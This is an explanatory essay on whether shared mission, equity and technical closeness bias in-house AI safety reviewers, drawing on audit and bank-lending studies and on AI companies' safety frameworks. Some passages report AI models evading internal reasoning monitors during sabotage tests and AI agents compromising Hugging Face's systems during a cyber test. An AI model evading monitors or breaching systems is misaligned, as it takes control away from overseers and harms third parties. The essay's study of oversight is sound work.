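# Do shared mission, equity and close technical ties bias safety staff at AI companies?

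## Who reviews safety inside an AI company, and what would capture look like?

Safety staff at an AI company are the employees who study, test or reduce the risks of the systems it builds. For instance, they check whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network, and whether it stays within its instructions when it works alone. Their findings bear on whether the company keeps training the model, lets its own engineers use it, and releases it to the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three leading developers, do much of this work in-house, under rules they wrote and publish as "safety frameworks". Laws have begun to cover the same matters. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union, but it kept its own framework as the foundation.

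The people who judge an AI system's risks work for the company that hopes to sell it. Other professions have long had similar problems, and audit researchers have tried to measure whether accountants who stay close to a client go easier on it. AI safety staff may be even closer to the people they check. They may own part of the company, believe in its mission and have the same training as the engineers whose models they test. It is hard to judge whether those ties bias them without knowing what safety staff do and who acts on their work.

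### Three jobs under one name

Safety researchers try to make models behave better. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, they changed the training data and how the company graded the model during training. They also built monitors, separate AI systems that read the model's written reasoning and can stop activity that looks unauthorised. OpenAI describes this work in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document it published with the model to report its tests and safety assessment.

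Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. In one test, OpenAI gave Astra 156 questions about laboratory procedures that had gone wrong and compared its answers with those of 12 experts with doctorates. In another, the company's security experts gave Astra the source code of a browser and of an operating-system kernel and told it to find a way to break in. They watched and could intervene for safety, but could not give hints.

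Other staff advise on a release or approve it. They mostly read results that colleagues produced, and they ask whether the safeguards are adequate for the danger.

Safety roles overlap. Someone who built a safeguard often understands best how it fails, so a company has good reason to ask that person to assess it. From here on, "safety reviewer" means any member of safety staff whose assessment bears on whether the company trains, uses or releases a system, whatever their job title.

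### Who writes the assessment and who decides

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company's own subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues then look for weak methods and gaps in the evidence, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, receive the report, the decision and the internal criticism afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to risks that other developers already create.

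Judgement matters more here than it once did. The first version of the policy matched capability levels to required safeguards and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not implement them in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. The current version has fewer fixed triggers and relies more on written arguments about risk. Those arguments are getting harder to make. In February Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out "requires assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

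Google DeepMind uses a "safety case", a written argument that the company has reduced a model's severe risks to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body reviews the case and must approve before general release (Google DeepMind, 2025). Later in 2025 the company extended these reviews to large internal rollouts of models above certain capability levels, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) identifies the body that approves model releases as the Launch Review forum, and describes a council of senior managers and Alphabet directors alongside it. Outsiders know less about how these bodies decide. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the governance section that the company added in April 2026 as thin, and the framework for still relying on internal judgement.

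A release decision can also set conditions, such as who gets access and which safeguards apply. Anthropic released one model as Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, for vetted users. A reviewer can therefore be too lenient about the conditions of a release without having to decide whether to stop it.

### One model from test to release

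OpenAI has published enough about Astra for readers to follow one model through the review process. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two danger levels. The company may not release a model that reaches "High" in some domain until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs such safeguards even during development. Staff report on the model's capabilities and safeguards separately. The Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders, reads both reports, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions and can delay a release, according to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025).

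Accounts differ on who staffs the testing. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

On the night of 6 August, after several days of test results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also halted some frontier training for two weeks in response to a separate incident, in which AI agents running a cyber test had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI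 says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra went on sale two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

OpenAI had to use judgement in rating Astra Critical. The threshold calls for working attacks, without human help, on "many" hardened real-world critical systems. In the browser test, Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but OpenAI's experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. They sent it back to attack the official release, and it succeeded after 12 more hours. Irregular, an outside security firm, saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges in one suite and none of the seven hardest, and Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A reviewer could have used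 these results to argue for a milder rating, so OpenAI's choice of Critical is some evidence against leniency, though a company that sells capable models can also benefit from calling one very capable.

The way a test is scored can determine whether a model crosses a warning line. On a 60-question biology test of tacit laboratory knowledge, Astra refused many questions and scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning line. Counting every refusal as correct raised the score to 90%. This is the cautious choice because a model may know the answer to a question it refuses. OpenAI published both figures and treated the model as High risk in biology.

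The decision that the safeguards were sufficient is harder to examine from outside. The system card summarizes an internal Safeguards Report but omits details that could help attackers. OpenAI states that the full report informed both the advisory group's recommendation and leadership's decision. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed on release day that Astra controlled its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. A reader can't tell from this finding and the launch whether the reviewers were satisfied, had doubts but kept quiet, or objected and were overruled.

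### Capture and the threats to independence

"Capture" comes from the study of regulation, where it describes an agency that ends up serving the industry it regulates. A safety reviewer is captured when they come to serve the interests or outlook of those under review instead of the people the review is meant to protect. This can happen without bribery, for example when a reviewer comes to see the risks as the product team does.

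Accountants have more exact terms for the conditions that can lead to capture. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) maintains an international code of ethics that defines a familiarity threat as the danger that a long or close relationship with a client or employer will make an accountant too sympathetic to its interests or too accepting of its work. A self-interest threat is the danger that a financial or other interest will improperly influence the accountant's judgement or behaviour. A threat is a circumstance, so identifying one does not accuse anyone. The code requires accountants to identify threats, assess how serious they are, and then remove them or put safeguards in place. The definition of a familiarity threat covers employers as well as clients, so it fits in-house safety staff.

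Anthropic's policy bars people from externally reviewing a Risk Report if they have a financial interest in the company, or if they are related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone who works there. The procedure for the in-house experts who draft the report has no matching rule, and it could hardly bar financial interests if employees receive part of their pay in shares. The company relies on other protections instead, including criticism from colleagues and channels for reporting breaches.

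### An ambiguous result a week before launch

Suppose a reviewer, Dana, tests whether a new model can carry out a network intrusion on its own. Her company's framework calls for stronger safeguards if the model succeeds in at least half of the runs. She runs the test 50 times. The model succeeds in 22 runs and fails in 22, and the testing software crashes in the other six. If Dana counts the crashes as failures, the success rate is 44% (22 of 50). If she leaves them out, it is 50% (22 of 44), and if she counts them as successes, it is 56% (28 of 50). Judging from the logs, the model was probably close to succeeding in most of the crashed runs. Repeating the test properly would take ten days, and the launch is in seven.

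Dana's judgement may soften. She reads the logs, remembers that the engineers were relaxed about the crashes, and sincerely concludes that 44% is the fair figure, although the logs are evidence against it. Her report puts the model below the threshold, her managers accept it in good faith, and the launch goes ahead. An outsider sees a system card with a score below the threshold and perhaps a footnote about software faults.

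Dana may instead stay silent. Suppose she thinks the model has probably crossed the threshold but reports 44% anyway because she does not want to be the person who delayed the launch. The outsider sees the same card, but now Dana knows it is misleading, and that can come out later through a message to a friend, a resignation or testimony in court. Reporting channels exist to bring it out sooner. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, offers more than one recipient, and promises to protect those who report from retaliation. It also shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, any of whom might notice that something is missing.

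Finally, management may overrule her. Dana writes that she cannot rule out that the threshold has been crossed and asks for ten more days, but the company launches on schedule. An outsider may notice an awkward sentence in the card, or hear about the dispute when someone leaves. The company has written records of her recommendation and the decision that contradicts it, and several people remember both. Management may have been reckless or may have had decent reasons, but either way Dana has not been captured, because she saw the problem and reported it.

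Softened judgement leaves the least evidence because nobody involved believes anything went wrong. A hotline or a promise of protection does not help, because Dana has nothing to report, and if asked in a survey whether she felt pressure, she would honestly answer no. Her report is also defensible when read alone, since test software does crash and treating an unfinished run as a failure is a normal convention. To show that her judgement had softened, someone would have to give the raw logs to a competent reviewer with no stake in the launch and compare the conclusions, or collect many such calls and see whether the doubtful ones nearly always favour release. Even that might not settle the question, because experts disagree about ambiguous results for ordinary reasons.

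The public record is skewed because protests and resignations mostly reveal reviewers who held to a severe judgement. A company with many public disputes may therefore have less capture than a company with none, though the company with none may just have safer models or better managers.

### What might bend judgement and what might steady it

Four features of work at AI companies are the main suspected sources of bias in safety reviews. A shared mission may lead reviewers to see a delay as a setback for a cause they believe in. Equity (shares, options or similar claims on the company's value) gives them a personal stake in its success. Technical kinship, the closeness that comes from shared training, methods and social circles, may lead them to make the same assumptions as the people who built the model. And if few other employers want their skills, objecting may risk a job they cannot easily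 replace.

Two things may counter these pressures. Many safety staff took the job because they fear what AI could do, and they may be slow to accept reassurance. Public scrutiny and outside review also give them reason to expect that someone without their ties will check their conclusions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes one example of outside review, the assessments that OpenAI began inside the company with four organisations in November.

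## What do audit and finance studies show about familiarity?

An auditor is an outside accountant who checks a company's financial statements and is usually paid by that company. If auditors are more lenient with clients they know well, they should let more errors through in those clients' statements. Researchers have looked for this pattern in many thousands of audits, and for a similar one in banking, where loan officers rate the borrowers they deal with and government examiners rate the banks they inspect.

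Familiarity here can mean tenure, the time a reviewer has worked with the same client, or social closeness, such as a shared university, a shared former employer or a feeling of belonging with the client. An auditor can work with a company for five years and stay distant, or find an old classmate on its board on the first day. The most careful studies of tenure mostly find that audit quality does not change as the years pass. Social ties do seem to matter, but they were associated with worse audits in a large Chinese study and better audits in a large American one.

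### Five years with the same partner

A senior accountant, called the lead partner, runs each audit and is responsible for it. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to hand over to a colleague after five years. Lawmakers hoped this would stop partners from growing too close to clients and bring a fresh perspective to the audit.

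*On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) tested both ideas with confidential records from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates US auditors. The study covered 3,333 clients of six large audit firms between 2008 and 2014, with more than 17,900 client-years (one client in one year) and 3,852 changes of partner.

Researchers cannot observe the quality of an audit directly, so they used several indirect measures. They checked whether a client later had to restate (correct) its published accounts, and whether inspectors found faults in the audit. They also looked at accruals, which include estimates such as how many customers will never pay. Managers can skew these estimates to inflate reported profits, and a lenient auditor might let them do so more.

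Almost none of the measures changed with the partner's tenure. The sample was large enough to detect a change in questionable accruals of 0.09% of a client's assets per year of tenure, or $900,000 for a client with $1 billion in assets. Faults were also common, with PCAOB inspectors reporting problems in 34% of the audits they examined. However, clients announced more restatements in the first two years after a new partner arrived, perhaps because newcomers noticed what their predecessors had missed. Gipper and colleagues also found a faint sign of decline with tenure when they counted only the major faults that audit firms found in their own inspections, but they advised caution because it was weak.

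A smaller study reached much the same conclusion from public data. Kuang, Whited and colleagues searched 1.3 million company filings and found 171 partner changes forced by the five-year rule, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020). They compared the accounts from the two years on either side of each change and found that their quality neither fell before the change nor rose after it. Material misstatements may have become more common under the new partner, but they are rare and 171 changes is a small sample.

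These results cover only a partner's first five years with a client, because the law requires a new partner after that. Gipper and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of decline. Five years may be too short for a partner to become lenient, or American auditors may face enough inspections and lawsuits to stay careful however well they know the client. Their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

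### When the troubled clients leave

An audit firm can keep a client for decades, even if it has to change the partner in charge. Most earlier research on audit firms found that longer relationships went with better audits, according to the review in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery* (Singer and Zhang, 2018). This does not by itself show that familiarity helps, because companies with poor accounts argue with their auditors more and replace them more often, so the clients that stay tend to be those with better accounts.

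Suppose an audit firm takes on 100 clients. Half are sound, with a 2% chance of a serious error in any year, and half are troubled, with a 10% chance, so the average error rate is 6%. Over five years, the firm loses five sound clients and 35 troubled ones. The remaining 45 sound and 15 troubled clients have an average error rate of 4%. The rate has fallen by a third even though no audit improved. This is selection bias, which occurs when the cases a researcher can still observe differ systematically from those that have dropped out.

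Selection can also hide harm. Suppose that five years of familiarity made the auditors laxer and raised every client's error rate by a quarter, to 2.5% for the sound clients and 12.5% for the troubled ones. The average for the 60 remaining clients would be 5%, still lower than the 6% at the start. A researcher who compared the two averages would conclude that long relationships improve audits, even though each remaining client's audit had got worse.

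Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, showed that long client-auditor relationships already differed from short ones at the outset, before tenure could have had any effect. To avoid this bias, they followed the same pairs of client and audit firm over time and found no evidence that quality changed. They concluded that the earlier findings probably reflect which clients stay with their auditor.

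Something similar may happen among partners. In the records that Gipper and colleagues studied, 38% of partner changes came before the five-year limit. Some had ordinary causes, such as retirement or promotion. Where no such cause was apparent, the client was more likely to have restated its accounts in the year before the change, and inspectors were more likely to have found faults. Audit firms seem to remove some partners whose work is poor. The partners who reach their fifth year may therefore be better than average, which could mask a modest decline in the quality of partners' work over time.

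Singer and Zhang found evidence that longer auditor tenure does harm. They studied companies that had restated their accounts and counted the consecutive annual reports that contained the error. They measured the audit firm's tenure only up to the year the misstatement began, so that a long-running error could not affect the tenure figure. In the first ten years of a relationship, each additional year was associated with a misstatement that lasted about 2% longer, or about a week for an error that would otherwise have lasted a year. After ten years, further tenure made no clear difference.

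Singer and Zhang also used a natural experiment. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed in 2002, and its clients had to find new auditors whether or not their accounts were sound. Singer and Zhang matched former Andersen clients whose misstatements had begun in 2000 or 2001 with companies whose misstatements began in the same quarter but that kept their auditor. The misstatements at the former Andersen clients ended sooner. This is good evidence that a new auditor can find what an old one has missed, because the clients did not choose when to switch. However, auditors who replaced Andersen in 2002 had an unusually strong reason to search hard, so an ordinary change of auditor might achieve less.

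Both findings could be right, because Zhou and colleagues measured general quality, while Singer and Zhang measured how long known errors lasted. An auditor may make no more mistakes in the eighth year than in the first and still be slow to find the old ones, because rejecting a figure this year means admitting that accepting it last year was a mistake, which a new auditor would not have to do. If so, the problem comes from having approved the earlier work and can arise without any friendship with the client.

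### Classmates and former colleagues

Following the same pairs of people over time reveals little about the effect of social closeness, because a tie such as having been classmates does not change from one year of an audit to the next. Researchers have to compare companies that have such ties with companies that do not, and hope that the two groups are otherwise alike.

Audit reports in China name the individual auditors, which makes it a convenient place to study their social ties. *Do social ties between external auditors and audit committee members affect audit quality?*, by He, Pittman and colleagues, matched those names with the members of each company's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit for the board. An early version of the study covered 6,998 company-years from 2004 to 2010. In 18% of them, an auditor and a committee member had attended the same university.

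The odds of issuing a modified opinion, a report that adds a warning or reservation to the usual clean verdict, were about a third lower for auditors with such a tie. For a company with the sample's average chance of 7.6%, that would lower the chance to about 5.2%.

Auditors with ties to the audit committee had apparently given clean reports to accounts that did not deserve them. He and colleagues found that companies with a tie had 36% higher odds of later correcting that year's accounts. For a company with the average 11.4% chance of a correction, that would mean a chance of about 14.9%. Regulators also more often punished these companies for misreporting. These findings count against a more favorable explanation for the fewer warnings, that trust between auditor and committee helped companies fix problems before the report came out.

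The reason is less clear. He and colleagues think it implausible that higher fees acted as a bribe, because fees were only about 3% higher where a tie existed, some 15,800 yuan per audit, and an auditor who let a fraud through could lose a licence or go to prison. They suggest that goodwill and a sense of obligation led to unconscious errors, which would be softened judgement. That may well be right, but the data would look the same if auditors had noticed problems and kept silent. The researchers also expected closer ties to do more harm, for instance when the classmate chaired the committee or came from the same department. Some of their estimates supported this, but most direct comparisons between closer and looser ties showed no reliable difference.

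Christensen, Omer and colleagues (2019), in *Affiliated Former Partners on the Audit Committee*, found almost the opposite in the United States. They studied 22,840 company-years between 2004 and 2012, all at clients of the four largest audit firms. In 6% of them, the audit committee included a former partner of the firm doing the audit. These companies had 21% lower odds of later restating their accounts. They also had 35% lower odds of dismissing the audit firm the following year, as one would expect if former partners remain loyal to it.

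Accounting expertise alone does not seem to explain the better audits, because former partners of other large audit firms brought no similar improvement. Christensen and colleagues think a former partner of the company's own auditor understands how that firm works and can help its staff and the audit committee communicate. Fees were about 3% lower in companies with such a partner on the committee, which also counts against the idea that these partners were doing their old firm favours.

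Some of the improvement may be due to errors going undiscovered. Accounts are restated only if somebody finds an error, and companies with a former partner on the committee were less likely to bring in a new auditor who might find one. The researchers adjusted for how long the audit firm had served, but no adjustment can count errors that nobody has found.

The effect of a tie may also depend on money. *Do Alma Mater Ties Between the Auditor and Audit Committee Affect Audit Quality?* (2022), in which the "alma mater" is the audit firm, found that companies with the firm's alumni on the audit committee bought more non-audit services from it. Audit quality was lower where the alumni ties came with significantly more of these purchases.

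Christensen and colleagues suggest that their results might differ from the Chinese ones because American regulation is stricter, because long professional experience at a firm is a different bond from a shared university, and because only 6% of the Chinese sample had one of the four largest firms as auditor. In the published version of the Chinese study, which covers a wider range of ties, He and colleagues found no evidence of harm among the clients of those four firms.

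US evidence partly supports the regulatory explanation. Christensen and colleagues describe two studies of the late 1990s that found worse accounts at companies whose executives or directors had come from the audit firm. Research on the years after Sarbanes–Oxley found no consistent harm from such executives, but the law changed many things at once, so it is hard to say which of them mattered.

### Loyalty to the client and to the profession

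A shared university is only a rough sign of closeness, since many graduates feel no attachment to their old classmates. Some researchers have tried to measure the feeling directly, using organisational identification, the degree to which people define themselves by membership of an organisation. An auditor who identifies with a client may feel its successes and embarrassments as their own.

Bamber and Iyer surveyed 252 practising auditors for *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity* (2007). Auditors who identified more with a client were more likely to accept the client's preferred position. More experienced auditors and those who identified strongly with their profession were less likely to do so. An auditor can feel loyal to both the client and the profession, and their leniency may depend on which loyalty is stronger.

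Swedish research has reached similar conclusions. In *Auditors' identification with their clients*, Svanberg and Öhman (2015) surveyed 141 auditors at smaller firms and reported results consistent with their prediction that identification harms objectivity. In *Client-identified auditor's initial negotiation tactics*, researchers asked 152 experienced partners how they would handle a negotiation with their largest client. The more the partners identified with the client, the more they favoured conceding and compromising.

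Herda and Lavelle distinguished auditors' identification with a client from their commitment to it in *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, and found that the two had opposite effects on objectivity. A questionnaire that asked auditors only how close they felt to a client could miss both effects because they could cancel out.

All four studies rely on auditors' own answers. Auditors may misjudge how they would act in a real dispute. An agreeable auditor might also report both warm feelings for the client and a willingness to give way, without the first causing the second. The surveys are better evidence that attachment and leniency go together than of how many real errors auditors let through because of attachment.

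### Loan officers who held back bad news

Audit studies can rarely show whether a reviewer missed a problem or kept quiet about it. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008), a study of bank lending, comes closer. It uses a multinational bank's internal records on 100 loan officers and 1,248 business borrowers in Argentina. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm, then rated the firm's risk every month from 1 (safest) to 5. The bank's policy was to move officers to different borrowers after about three years.

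The researchers compared these ratings with those that other banks gave the same firms. During an officer's first two years with a borrower, the ratings became more optimistic and less useful for predicting default. By the end of the second year, after allowing for the other banks' ratings, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than those rated 1. The optimism disappeared in the third year, as a handover approached. By the end of that year, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default than those rated 1.

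The bank also used a computer formula to rate the same firms from their accounts and repayment records. Those ratings showed no such swing, so the borrowers had not suddenly changed. The officers' ratings improved even when the handover did not happen in the third year, which means the improvement came from the prospect that a successor would soon look at the file.

Reporting bad news could hurt an officer's career, which gave officers a reason to delay. Officers who downgraded a borrower in their third year went on to manage 15% fewer firms. But the damage was two to four times as large if they said nothing and their successor exposed the problem. Successors who reported bad news in their first six months suffered no penalty, because nobody blamed them for an old loan. Among the oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably settled, an approaching handover had no effect on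 what they reported.

The officers seem much more likely to have withheld bad news than to have misjudged the borrowers. If two years of friendly contact had sincerely persuaded them that weak borrowers were sound, an approaching handover should not have changed their minds. The career penalties fit better with officers who already knew the borrowers were weak, though some may have looked harder once they expected a successor to check. The officers were also reporting on loans they had recommended themselves, and the pattern was stronger among those who had arranged more lending. Time with the borrower mattered partly because it made the officer responsible for the outcome. Long-serving auditors have a similar problem with the previous year's figures, which they approved themselves.

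Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, also studied mandatory rotation of loan officers and found that it can make performance worse. Rotation disciplines officers when a manager can check the facts and see who was at fault. But when the important information consists of impressions that nobody can verify, the manager cannot tell whether the old officer or the new one neglected the work, so both can shirk.

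### What time with a client teaches

Another drawback of rotation is that the departing auditor takes away knowledge of the client. A newcomer does not know which subsidiary always reports late or which manager's estimates tend to be optimistic. Bamber and Iyer warn about attachment but also point out that auditors need familiarity with a client to do the job well.

Audit firms work hard to limit the loss of client knowledge when a new partner takes over. Gipper and colleagues found that total audit hours rose after the change and then fell steadily. At large clients, the incoming partner seems to have shadowed the outgoing one beforehand. *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation* (2017) attributes effects on fees and audit timeliness to the client knowledge that a departing partner takes away.

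The value of experience also varies with the client. Bell, Causholli and Knechel studied 265 American audits that an international firm had graded internally, according to a summary by the University of Kentucky. First-year audits tended to get lower grades. For publicly traded clients, quality then rose slowly, taking more than 13 years to become clearly better than in the first year. For private clients, it rose quickly but eventually fell back to the first-year level. The study compared different clients rather than following the same ones over time, so selection may explain part of the pattern. Still, the pattern fits the idea that learning outweighs complacency in some settings and the reverse in others.

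As an auditor gets to know a client, growing leniency can cancel out the benefit of greater knowledge. He et al. follow the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo in defining audit quality as the chance that an auditor both detects an error and reports it. Suppose a new auditor detects 80% of errors and reports 95% of those, so that 76 out of 100 errors reach the report. Some years later, the same auditor knows the client better and detects 95% of errors, but has become reluctant to cause trouble and reports only 80% of those, so 76 still reach the report.

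A researcher who counted uncorrected errors would see no change, because the total was 24 both times. At first the auditor failed to notice 20 errors and kept quiet about four, and later failed to notice five and kept quiet about 19. The finding that audit quality does not decline with tenure on average could therefore mean that auditors do not become more lenient, or that they become more lenient about as fast as they get better at noticing errors. The usual measures of audit quality cannot rule out the second explanation, which would be worrying for anyone who hoped that a long-serving reviewer would speak up.

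The knowledge a relationship brings may also help explain why ties and tenure have different effects. An auditor learns about a client's books over years of working with it. A shared university creates goodwill but gives the auditor no knowledge of the client, so there is less to offset any leniency. A former partner on the audit committee, however, brings useful knowledge of how the auditors work. This explanation is a guess that fits the main results, and nobody has tested it directly across the three settings.

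Bank examiners illustrate the value of being close. They work for the government, visit banks to inspect their records and give each bank a confidential rating. Beyhagdi, Chae and colleagues (2026) compared these ratings with what would be expected from public information alone. The ratings differed more from that expectation when examiners worked on site, when they were based near the bank, and when the bank was privately held. These differences were also related to how the banks later behaved, which suggests that the examiners had learned something real. Slides from a research conference, Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), draw the same conclusion and add that examinations lead banks to recognise loan losses sooner.

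None of this shows that the examiners stayed impartial, since a rating can contain valuable private information and still be slightly too favorable. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has warned about this risk. Its *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019) describes "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share the industry's views, usually through shared education or experience. Banks can also put pressure on examiners through relationships formed while the examiners are embedded there, according to FinTech Futures' *GAO urges FDIC to stop examiners fishing for bank jobs*. These warnings do not measure how often examiners give in to such influence.

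Bank regulators have tried to keep examiners' knowledge of the banks they supervise while limiting their attachment to them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises the largest American banks, moves the lead examiner of each large bank to another one every five years and has different staff review the findings before the bank receives the conclusions. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation rotates the examiners in charge of large banks, but did not require rotation for certain case managers who oversee the same banks. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that the Government Accountability Office has urged it to do so, out of concern that long assignments could affect decisions about when to escalate a problem.

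## Does that evidence apply to employees who review AI systems?

A bank regulator that worries an examiner is too close to one bank can send the examiner to another. An AI company can't do the same with its safety reviewers because it has no other company to send them to. The reviewers also answer to the same chief executive as the engineers whose models they assess.

Most of the evidence on familiarity concerns outside auditors. They work for a separate firm, hold a licence, apply rules they didn't write and see many similar companies, and their mistakes often come to light. Safety reviewers have few of these protections. Most of these differences should make familiarity more harmful, though the lack of similar cases could make it more or less so.

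### What auditors have that safety reviewers lack

A safety reviewer who quarrels with a product team will still see its members at lunch and may need their help with the next model. An audit partner who quarrels with a client is less exposed, because the firm has many clients and can usually afford to lose one, and the partner's office colleagues do not work for that client. Familiarity should therefore matter more for safety reviewers, mainly because speaking up has worse consequences for them. Employees also see things that an outsider would miss, such as a test run that failed for a suspicious reason, but that does not make them more willing to report problems.

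Auditors can lose their licence for approving false accounts, which gives them a selfish reason to stand up to a client. Bamber and Iyer's survey suggested that loyalty to the profession helps too. Safety reviewers have no licence to lose, and although many belong to a research community that would think badly of a whitewash, that community cannot stop anyone from practising. The lack of licensing should also make familiarity with the people whose work they review more harmful.

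AI companies write their own safety frameworks and can change them between models, whereas auditors apply accounting rules that their clients did not write. In February 2026, Anthropic was asking whether a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. By April, under a new version of its policy, it was asking whether a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The new threshold may be a better measure of danger. But a reviewer is in a weaker position to argue with a company that also defines the terms, and even a sincere reviewer can drift towards the company's reading of words such as "dramatic".

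The effect of having few comparable cases is hard to predict. An auditor who has seen 50 retailers knows what a normal allowance for unpaid bills looks like, but a safety reviewer may have seen only a handful of models, each able to do things the last one could not. The reviewer may therefore rely more on the opinions of nearby engineers. On the other hand, years of experience with one company's models become unusually valuable, because nobody can get that knowledge elsewhere.

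Bias is also hard to detect when there are few cases. Suppose impartial reviewers decide doubtful cases in favour of release half the time, and a biased reviewer does so 60% of the time. A researcher would need about 200 of the biased reviewer's doubtful cases to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Researchers who study auditors can compare thousands of cases, whereas an AI company makes only a few threshold decisions about each model.

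A safety reviewer's error may never come to light, whereas an accounting error may lead to a restatement that lets everyone see who approved the figures. Suppose a reviewer puts a model's chance of causing a disaster at 1 in 1,000 when the true chance is 1 in 100. There is still a 99% chance that no disaster happens, and the reviewer will then seem to have been right. The loan officers whom Hertzberg and colleagues studied held back bad news until they expected a successor to review the file, so a safety reviewer who expects no such check has less reason to report bad news.

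Some mistakes in AI safety do come to light, and companies sometimes respond with stricter assessments. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty created by recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

The most reassuring audit finding is that American partners do not become laxer over five years. It also applies least well to employees who review AI systems, because it may depend on the close scrutiny that American auditors face. The Argentine loan officers are a closer match, since they were employees reporting to their own bank.

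### Employees who check their own employer

Banks employ risk managers to stop colleagues from making dangerous bets, which is close to what AI companies ask of safety reviewers. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2010), Ellul and Yerramilli scored the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies on how strong and independent their risk management was, based on how they organised it. Companies that scored high in 2006, before the financial crisis, had less money in mortgage-backed securities issued without government backing and traded less in certain derivatives. They also had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008.

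A cautious bank might both hire strong risk managers and avoid risky securities, in which case the managers wouldn't be the cause of its lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore compared each company with itself between 2000 and 2008, adjusting for size, profitability, corporate governance and how closely the chief executive's pay followed performance. Stronger risk management still went with lower risk. The later journal version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* covers 1995 to 2010 and reports that banks with high risk-management scores also had fewer bad loans during the crisis. Some doubt remains about whether risk management lowered the risk, because a bank that became more cautious might have changed its risk management and its investments at the same time.

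The index measures the standing of a whole department, so it cannot show whether any one manager's judgement softened or whether anyone kept quiet. It is most relevant to whether executives overrule risk managers, since they find it harder to ignore one who has authority. The results are also a reason not to dismiss in-house review, because employees who depended on the bank for their pay seem to have restrained it, at least where the bank had given them the power to do so.

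A company can also create an oversight post without giving its holder power. After the financial crisis, US law required large banks to have a chief risk officer who reports directly to the chief executive and to a risk committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* raises the possibility that banks would comply but treat the requirement as a nuisance. An AI company could do the same with a safety team, and its organisation chart would not show this.

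Some companies use their internal audit department, which checks the company's own accounts and controls, to train future managers. An auditor may therefore spend two years reviewing a division and then apply for a job in it. The auditor learns how the division works but also has a reason not to upset the person who runs it. The most likely failure is that the auditor leaves a known problem out of the report, since this improves their chances of getting the job whatever they privately think. Safety staff who hope to move to a research or product team have the same incentive.

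The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, lets certain employees of aircraft makers approve designs on its behalf, partly because it lacks the staff to check everything itself. Some of Boeing's engineers had this role, so Boeing paid them while they were supposed to represent the regulator. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives investigated. It reported in 2020 that some of these employees had known of safety concerns and had not told the regulator. That looks like silence, though some of them may sincerely have thought the concerns were minor. The case cannot show how often such silence occurs, because the committee was studying an aircraft that had already failed.

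### When people can read the evidence both ways

Softened judgement leaves little evidence inside a company, so psychological research can help. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that professionals often do not realise how far conflicts of interest have compromised them, which they call "moral seduction". One possible reason is that people respond to their own interests quickly and automatically, but have to think deliberately to apply a professional duty. Self-interest may therefore shape an auditor's first reading of the figures before the auditor stops to think about independence.

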